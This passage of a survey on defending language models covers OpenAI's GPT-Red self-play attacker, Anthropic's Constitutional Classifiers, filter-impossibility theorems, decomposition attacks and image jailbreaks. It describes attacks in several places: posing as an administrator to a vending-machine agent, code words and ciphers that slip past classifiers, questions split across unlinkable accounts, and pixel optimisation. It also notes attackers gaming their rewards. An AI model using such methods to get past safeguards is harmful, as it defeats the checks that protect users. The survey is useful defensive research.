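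### How GPT-Red trains

Each round of self-play has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and one of several defender models.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually one tool response, and a goal, such as sending a password to an outside server. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, comments from judge models and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. It can revise the draft, or write code to test many variants at once.
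4. Programs and judge models check that the final attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack and runs the defender again from that point. The trial runs in step 3 don't count, so a lucky success there earns nothing unless the attack works again.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
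7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the reward for completing the task, a defender could learn to ignore everything that tools return. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found a milder form of this in models trained by other methods. In one task, the model had to change a password using a verification code it could look up with its tools. The original model finished the task, but the defended one stopped and asked the user for the code.

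The validity checks deal with a different shortcut. An attacker can score easily by changing something a real outsider could never reach, such as the format of the search tool's output, or by exploiting errors in the marking. In one task, the system prompt banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program marked the reply as a violation. If such attacks earned rewards, the attacker would stop looking for real weaknesses and the defender would learn to avoid normal behaviour, such as answering in Chinese. In jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject messages that already contain the harmful text and only ask for a translation.

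### Why one defender is not enough

When Wallace and colleagues used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. A trick that works on that defender earns rewards, so the attacker keeps using it until the defender learns to resist it. With several defenders that are robust to different attacks, no single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each one's weakness. In one experiment with nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed, attacks found against one model often failed on the other eight.

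In RL-Hammer, an attacker trained on GPT-5-mini similarly succeeded in 92% of cases on that model and none on GPT-5. Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the attacker for varied attacks, but it raised its variety score by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training against a varied set of defenders is harder to cheat, because superficial changes to one attack won't beat a model that resists it.

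In a smaller experiment on instruction-hierarchy tasks, OpenAI also tested whether a defender becomes more robust when the attacker learns too. It trained one defender against a fixed attacker, a second against a fixed attacker that could query the defender, and a third against an attacker trained through self-play. The third became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. However, this result is based on an average over six sets of attacks, five of which came from OpenAI's own automated attackers.

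### OpenAI's results

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios recreated from a 2025 contest in which people wrote prompt injections (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026). Part of the advantage comes from being able to query the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without any queries, and much better when it could make them. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

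GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 took no part in the self-play. GPT-5.6 learned from a very large and varied set of attacks, but the attacker was no longer learning. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way for several previous models, so the attacker and the released model go through about one round of training per release.

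OpenAI ran three main tests of indirect injection on GPT-5.6:

- **Held-out attacks and tasks.** OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept back one dataset from each domain, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests.
- **A new attack by GPT-Red.** In the recreated contest, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.
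- **The contestants' own attacks.** OpenAI replayed the human attacks from 2025, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them once a person had corrected one marking error.

The third result is the weakest evidence, because the contestants wrote those attacks for older models and could not adapt them. The second test uses an adaptive attacker, but its 4% is a share of attempts, including early drafts that the attacker later improved. It can't be compared with the 84% against GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios, because an attacker can fail on most attempts and still succeed in many scenarios. On the other hand, OpenAI ran the second test without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, and marking errors prevent any model from getting a perfect score on some of the tests.

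### Tests by other organisations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three versions of the model: Sol, the largest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives figures for indirect injection and notes that the results still need independent testing.

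Two sets of results from outside OpenAI are less favourable. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, on an indirect injection benchmark. In *Heads of Security* (2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues trained an RL-Hammer attacker against Luna.

| Test of indirect injection | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
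| GPT-Red, average per attempt (TechRepublic) | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Anthropic's figures, within 15 attempts (Schneier) | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| RL-Hammer trained on Luna, one attempt (Shilov and colleagues) | not tested | not tested | 36% |

In Anthropic's figures, Sol is barely better than GPT-5.5, which attackers beat 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts. The rate for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 was 2.0%. The three versions also rank in reverse order, with Luna best against GPT-Red and worst here. Perhaps all three learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack, and the larger ones learned more about resisting attacks in general. This is only a guess, because the differences in the first row are under one percentage point and the two tests used different scenarios and attacks.

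In Anthropic's figures, a single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's 3.77%. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, as with the jailbreaks in the previous section.

Shilov and colleagues found, as earlier studies had, that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones. The benchmark's ready-made attacks never worked on Luna, and attackers trained on other models succeeded in at most 6% of cases at the same reasoning setting. The attacker trained on Luna itself succeeded in 36% of 100 new test cases, and in 40% when Luna reasoned less. It made about 99,000 attempts during training, which a company could notice. Success also meant only that Luna's first tool call was to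 the attacker's chosen tool. But the attacker was an 8-billion-parameter model, far smaller than GPT-Red. Luna did better than earlier OpenAI models. With a similar set-up, RL-Hammer had reached 72% on GPT-5 and 92% on GPT-5-mini.

### Whether the loop can keep pace

GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. Few other developers could afford a run that size. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

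GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. According to the system card, Sol resists multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers that test provisional, but the result fits the idea that robustness improves mainly against the kinds of attack used in training.

Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to give the next attacker a better learning signal. That may be optimistic, since a defender that almost never fails gives almost no signal. Shilov and colleagues ran into this problem with their own defence. An attacker trained directly against it succeeded in only 3% of test cases, while one trained against a weaker defence succeeded in 10%. A low success rate can therefore mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker failed to learn. OpenAI's set-up reduces the problem by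 giving the attacker many queries and a mix of defenders, some of them weaker. The company describes GPT-6 Astra, released after GPT-5.6, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

### Cheaper ways to train

Shilov and colleagues' defence trains very little of the model. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The defence gives each head a set of adjustable gates. When a head processes trusted text, its attention to an untrusted token is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1:

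$$\text{weight}_j\;\propto\;\sigma(g)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here q and k_j are the vectors whose similarity normally determines the attention to token j, d is their dimension, and σ(g) is the learned gate. Heads involved in following instructions can stop attending to a web page while other heads still attend to it. The method adds only 18,432 trainable parameters to the open model GPT-OSS-20B.

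Training on a fixed set of simple injections usually leads to overfitting, but with gates trained this way, the strongest RL-Hammer attacker succeeded in only 10% of cases, compared with 97% with no defence and 85% with SecAlign's training. Perhaps the gates have too few parameters to memorise much of the wording of particular attacks. However, one attacker reached 36% when the model reasoned less, and an attacker with full access to the weights could still break half the test cases by using about three times as much computing power as on the undefended model. The developer must also label in advance which text is untrusted, and the gates don't protect against jailbreaks that the user types.

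Dhouib and colleagues designed their method, RAISED, to keep the model useful. A frozen copy of the model first solves a task with no injection present. The model in training then sees the same task, sometimes with an injection added, and learns to give each next token the same probability as the frozen copy did. This trains it to act as if the injection weren't there, while still using legitimate instructions from tools. On AgentDojo, RAISED reduced attack success on the open model Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%. It lowered ordinary task completion by one percentage point, compared with seven for SecAlign's improved training method. Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED only against static attacks. Meta-SecAlign had also resisted static attacks before an adaptive attack broke it.

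## Classifiers that screen what goes into and comes out of a model

A developer can also screen a model's inputs and outputs with a separate safety classifier, without changing the model itself. Attackers got past all four off-the-shelf prompt-injection filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. Anthropic has built more capable classifiers for the narrower job of stopping people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

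### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a written set of rules that they call a constitution. It lists content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as high-school chemistry. They turn the rules into a working screen in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, and replies to them.
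2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
3. The team fine-tunes two language models on this data, together with a large pool of harmless requests.
4. One of the two reads each prompt before the main model replies. The other reads the reply while the main model is writing it.

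If a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new training data without touching the main model.

The output screen has to judge a reply before it is complete, because users see the text as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. One high estimate is enough to end the reply, so the score that matters after T tokens is the highest so far:

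$$\max_{\tau\le T}\;P(\text{whole reply harmful}\mid\text{first }\tau\text{ tokens})$$

Training directly on this maximum is unstable because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore start by training on every token's estimate and gradually shift towards the maximum.

### Three tests of the 2025 system

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine reports answered more than six questions. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, either by asking a milder question or by getting a very long answer that happened to mention many of the points on the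 grader's list.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test shows that a very strict screen can resist skilled attackers for a long time, but no company could sell a product that refuses so many ordinary requests.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version for chemical weapons only. They chose its thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. The classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Running the model took 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of real traffic. Some of the jailbreaks were designed to get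 past classifiers, but none were adjusted based on this version's responses.

Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test in February 2025 in which people did adapt their attacks. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count, which a real attacker would have to find out some other way. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have responded to the attacks.

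### What the 2026 version changed

The 2025 system had a structural weakness because each classifier checked only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or had the model answer in code words. A reply about "food flavorings" looks innocent without the prompt that gives the phrase another meaning. The new system uses an "exchange" classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt.

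Reading both the input and the output made screening 50% more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the exchanges it flags get a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the main model's own internal values ψ after each token t:

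$$p_t=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t+b)$$

W and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The main model has already computed ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. In training, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the second stage combines their scores and does better than either alone.

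Paid testers attacked each design. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
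| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is clearer than the gain in robustness. Anthropic puts the final system's cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Testers found one vulnerability in that system in 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so the result could be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading both the prompt and the response helps. But the questions, the payments and the guarded model also changed between tests, and could explain some of the difference.

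Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% from the small 2025 sample. The drop is about a third relative to the rebuilt 2025 design, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated attacks have since evaded classifiers that Anthropic had deployed.

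Jailbreaks complicated enough to evade a classifier can also spoil the model's answers, as developers had hoped, but the loss shrinks as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues found that one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Across 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues found that the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score without a jailbreak, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at length.

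### Why rare misuse limits how strict a screen can be

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and that the screen wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. For each harmful request there are 99,999 legitimate ones, and the screen flags about 100 of them. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, TPR the share of harmful requests that the screen flags and FPR the share of legitimate ones that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

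$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

With π = 1/100,000 and a screen that catches 95% of harmful requests, the formula gives:

| False-positive rate | Legitimate requests flagged per harmful request | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 49% |

The result depends heavily on π. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) works through the same problem with 8% of queries malicious. At that rate, a detector that correctly classifies only 90% of malicious queries and 90% of benign ones is right in 44% of the cases it flags. This is far more than for the better screen above, because malicious queries are 8,000 times as common.

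A developer can catch more harmful requests by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this also blocks more legitimate ones. Suppose 100 out of ten million requests are harmful, and lowering the threshold raises the share caught from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The classifier would then stop four more harmful requests and refuse about 40,000 more legitimate ones, or about 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

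Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. If a wrong refusal costs c and answering a harmful request costs h, the developer should block a request when

$$\frac{P(\text{request}\mid\text{harmful user})}{P(\text{request}\mid\text{legitimate user})}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c}{h}$$

Here (1 − π)/π is about 100,000. If one harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 wrong refusals, the developer should block only requests that a harmful user is at least 100 times as likely to send as a legitimate user. If one harmful answer is as bad as a million wrong refusals, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the developer should block even many requests that a legitimate user is more likely to send. A company can use this reasoning to justify a very broad screen against biological weapons, such as the one that blocked almost all biology queries when Claude Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's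 biology safeguards* (2026) describes narrowing that screen.

A cascade eases the problem by making harmful requests more common in the traffic that reaches the accurate classifier. The probe in the 2026 system passes on about 5.5% of traffic. If that includes nearly all harmful requests, their share rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,500.

Long sessions make it worse. If each check has a false-positive rate q, a harmless session with m independent checks triggers at least one false alarm with probability

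$$1-(1-q)^m$$

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per check would interrupt 63% of harmless sessions with 1,000 checks. So *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a probe on harmless sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. In a separate test, attacks by outside testers succeeded at least once for 77 of 88 harmful behaviours before monitoring. With the monitor, 16 still had a successful attack that it missed.

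### When the screen is weaker than the model

A filter that reads every message has to use much less compute than the model, which usually makes it less capable too. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can be unable to detect harmful prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

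The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a fixed amount of time to solve, however many processors work on them at once. The best-known puzzle is to compute

$$r^{\,2^t}\bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

where p and q are large secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q has to square r over and over, t times in a row. The puzzle's maker knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) and finish almost at once.

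The construction hides a harmful request as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker gives an ordinary model these bits instead, and it writes a prompt that looks just like its other innocent prompts.
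3. The guarded model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter could follow the same steps, but the attacker sets t so high that it would run out of time.

Two further theorems show that any filter that runs in polynomial time, as essentially every practical program does, can be defeated if the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It needs public-key encryption if the model instead publishes a key that anyone can use. A fourth theorem, again based on time-lock puzzles, shows that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can detect, even one that runs for longer than the model.

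Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. As a statement about guarantees for every possible model, this follows from the theorems, but they leave a lot open:

- They show that such models can exist, not that any chatbot in use is one. Someone would have to build or train the model to decode hidden bits.
- They don't cover a filter that reads the model's internal values, as the probe in the 2026 system does.
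- The first theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the model.
- Where harm is easy to recognise, they agree that an output filter is trivial to build. If a model decrypts a hidden request and answers in plain words, an output screen can still catch the answer.

A milder form of the problem occurs in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not, and Cunningham and colleagues made their second-stage classifier by fine-tuning Haiku 4.5. A classifier can block a cipher without being able to read it, and Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to stop prompts that set up coded communication. This works as long as coded text looks coded, but in Ball and colleagues' construction it looks like an ordinary prompt.

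### Harmful work split into harmless parts

Even a classifier as capable as the model it screens may miss harm that is spread across several messages. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker can break a harmful question into smaller ones that many people ask for good reasons, then combine the answers. Because no single reply breaks a rule, a model that resists every jailbreak would still be vulnerable to this attack.

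They tested this with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. A small model answered each question alone, then again after putting sub-questions to a larger model behind a filter. They scored the information gained as

$$p_{\text{after}}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where each p is the probability that the small model gives to the correct answer. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions scored 0.95 on average, against 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. The filter raised 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak, and an attack typically took six messages. On chemistry, Mistral's advantage could have been chance, but a second attacker, Llama 8B, did clearly better by splitting in both subjects. Picking the right option in a quiz is, of course, a long way from building a weapon.

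Glukhov and colleagues also prove that limiting such leaks costs legitimate users something. One defence they analyse answers with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. If a single answer can leak at most L, this keeps the expected leak per question below ε when

$$t=\frac{\varepsilon}{L}$$

When the answers are independent, their leaks add up, so limiting the total to L over ten questions means setting ε, the limit per answer, to L/10. The model may then answer only one relevant question in ten, and honest users who ask the same questions lose 90% of the benefit. A more general theorem shows that under any defence that limits leaks this way, honest users can still learn a lot, but only to the extent that what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know.

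Splitting a task takes some expertise, and Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with people who have none. They count universal jailbreaks rather than single leaks because a novice needs detailed, correct answers at nearly every step and can't tell which answers are wrong. This reasoning applies less when a freely available model can plan the questions for the novice, as the small models did in Glukhov and colleagues' tests.

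The obvious remedy is to screen a user's whole history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a monitor has to compare a user's conversations, because it will miss tasks split between them if it judges each one alone. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that such a monitor's miss rate on dangerous histories limits how often the defence fails, while its false-alarm rate limits how much help honest users lose. The developer therefore faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as when screening single messages. The monitor also has to know which conversations belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that earlier successes came from monitors that could see the whole shared history, which an attacker can hide by spreading the questions over accounts that nobody can link.

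### Guarding a known secret

Output screening is much easier when the developer knows exactly what must not get out. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a database access ID, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract them with ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, reusing and rewriting the attacks that had worked best. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of security testing.

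| Defence | Round of the first near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Input screen (fixed patterns and a classifier) | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking of instructions, stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |

The failures came suddenly, after long periods with almost no leaks. In the first 25 rounds, the defence that repeats its rules at both ends leaked only a fragment of its instructions, so a short test would have made it look effective. The output filter blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with all the other defences, 15,000 attacks in total, and recorded no leaks.

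That zero is weaker evidence for the filter than it seems, because the filter and the program that counts leaks both look for exact matches. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, both would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They also write that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but the combination of all the defences except the output filter did better than this suggests. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks on it leaked anything, and the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scores 0.30, so the attacker got no secret in that run in a form the program could recognise.

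The filter still has an advantage over a screen for dangerous chemistry. It compares a reply with a short list, so no argument can change the result, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. It also has almost no base-rate problem when the secret is random. There are about 10³¹ possible codes of 20 letters and digits, so a legitimate reply will almost never contain the right one by chance, and the developer can block every match. Nobody can write such a list for weapons, because the same sentence about a chemical may be homework, safety advice or a step towards an attack.

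The developer can avoid the remaining risk of a password leaking in encoded form by keeping the password out of the prompt and having a separate program use it on the model's behalf, so that the model never sees it and can't reveal it.

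## Models that take images and audio, reason at length or route among experts

Most of the defences covered so far protect a model that reads text and writes its reply one word at a time. Many current models also take pictures and speech, read very long prompts or reason before they answer, and a few do not write word by word. Safety training on only ordinary text conversations may not cover these features.

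When such a model fails, the feature itself may be hard to protect, or the developer may have done too little safety training for it. Too little training can cause a large failure on its own. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with the same text attack in English, where 97% of its replies were safe, and in Chinese, where 3% were. The architecture was the same in both tests, so it can't explain the difference. The most useful experiments change only the feature or only the training, but few studies do this.

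### Attacks that follow the gradient to the pixels

In a typical model that takes images, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a small network converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute how each pixel affects the probability of a particular reply and adjust all the pixels a little at a time. The same search is much harder in text because tokens can't change by small amounts.

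Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried both routes to make a chatbot write toxic phrases. The better of two existing text attacks, which could insert 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time on the open model Vicuna. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases for the older model GPT-2 that a brute-force search had already solved. The better attack solved only 11% of these, so its failures on Vicuna were poor evidence of robustness. GCG, a much stronger text attack, appeared a month later.

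PGD on the pixels succeeded every time within 500 steps on three open models, LLaVA, Mini GPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter. Success required only that the reply contain the chosen toxic words, which is a lower bar than correctly answering a dangerous question. The experiment included two versions of Mini GPT-4, one with a language model trained on human feedback and one without. The attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 2.71 on the first and 2.51 on the second. This difference is far smaller than the variation between images, so safety training in text gave this model no clear protection against altered pixels.

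### Why a picture that breaks one model seldom breaks another

Companies usually keep the weights of their best models private. An outsider would have to build the adversarial image on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. This is called a transfer attack. Such attacks often work between image classifiers, and GCG's text suffixes have transferred to commercial chatbots.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models to see whether images optimised to jailbreak some would also jailbreak others. An image optimised against one model, or against eight at once, always jailbroke those models in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not their language models had received safety training. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder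 or the same language model.

The pictures transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models had the same starting weights but one was trained on additional data, the picture raised the second model's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked directly. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together brought the target's score near the maximum, but an attacker seldom has that many for a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they failed to find pictures that transfer more widely, and do not claim that none exist.

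Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose two models give the same answer to every input, but the second holds its internal values in a rotated form. Any attack on the input works equally well on both. Now suppose the attacker instead adds a small change δ to the first model's internal values, and the output depends on those values through a vector w. The output moves by w·δ in the first model and by w·Qδ in the second, where Q is the rotation. For the strongest δ of a given size, the second effect divided by the first is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, this ratio averages zero, and its typical size is about

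$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, about 1.2% of the effect carries over to the second model, which is as likely to move in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Gupta and colleagues regard a picture as this kind of internal change, since it enters the language model as vectors, not words. Their experiments fit this view. A text suffix optimised on two image-reading models had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% on 14 others, while vectors optimised directly as input to one language model did almost nothing to others. One difficulty for this view is that all these image-reading models also share pixels as an input. Gupta and colleagues answer that pictures can transfer when two models represent images similarly enough after the connecting network, which also accounts for the near-copies.

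More recent work has achieved partial transfer. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, built one picture on a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and paired it with many different harmful requests. On five other open models, the average attack success rate on a standard set of requests rose from 6% to 52%. The effect on three small closed models was weaker:

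- GPT-4.1 nano went from 26% with no attack to 39%.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 28% to 42%.
- Claude 3 Haiku went from 6% to 16%.

The attack also changed the wording of the request, so the picture doesn't account for all of the rise. On four of the open models, the new wording alone succeeded 25% of the time, and adding the picture raised that to 58%. The requests put to the closed models left out the most harmful topics. These results show that such pictures can transfer, but they provide little evidence about larger commercial models, which none of these tests covered.

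### Harmful requests expressed in pictures

An attacker who can convey a harmful request in a picture doesn't need gradients. Safety training may teach a model to refuse a harmful sentence but not the same idea in a picture. To measure this, a tester has to give the same model the same attack as text and as a picture.

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did so with six models in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*. They wrote a request in code, replaced a harmful object or word with a harmless one, or turned it into a riddle. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one of up to five attempts succeeded, first for text and then for pictures. The two replacement attacks share one text version.

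| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 11% / 41% | 89% / 98% | 15% / 15% | 6% / 8% | 87% / 86% | 85% / 87% |
| Replaced object | 8% / 4% | 59% / 52% | 19% / 46% | 17% / 12% | 30% / 36% | 39% / 41% |
| Replaced word | 8% / 13% | 59% / 33% | 19% / 49% | 17% / 14% | 30% / 52% | 39% / 58% |
| Riddle | 40% / 14% | 68% / 52% | not tested / 6% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 30% | 62% / 38% |

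The picture did better than the text in only 11 of the 23 comparisons, although Azulay and colleagues conclude that there is a systematic gap between text and vision, citing Claude Haiku 4.5's result on coded requests. The gap is large in some models for some attacks, but for riddles the text did better. All six models take images, so that alone can't explain why Haiku has a gap of 30 points on coded requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro has none. Differences in training are a likelier cause, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm it.

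Picture attacks also had low success rates partly because models often misread the picture riddles and gave irrelevant answers, which counted as failed attacks. A model with better vision might solve the riddle and then comply with the request.

Azulay and colleagues tried a defence that uses a small classifier to read only the model's reply. It flagged most of the harmful replies to coded pictures and rarely flagged a refusal. The classifier doesn't have to understand images, because the harmful answer comes out in plain words however strange the picture is. Anthropic's output screens have the same advantage over screens on the prompt. This advantage disappears if the attacker can also get the model to encode its answer. The attacks in this test also weren't designed to get past the classifier.

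Ma and colleagues ran a broader test of five models in January 2026, using published sets of image attacks. They report the share of replies that were safe:

| Model | Plain harmful requests with images | Image attacks | Text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL | 83% | 79% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 75% | 41% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68% | 68% | 46% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72% | 59% | 31% |

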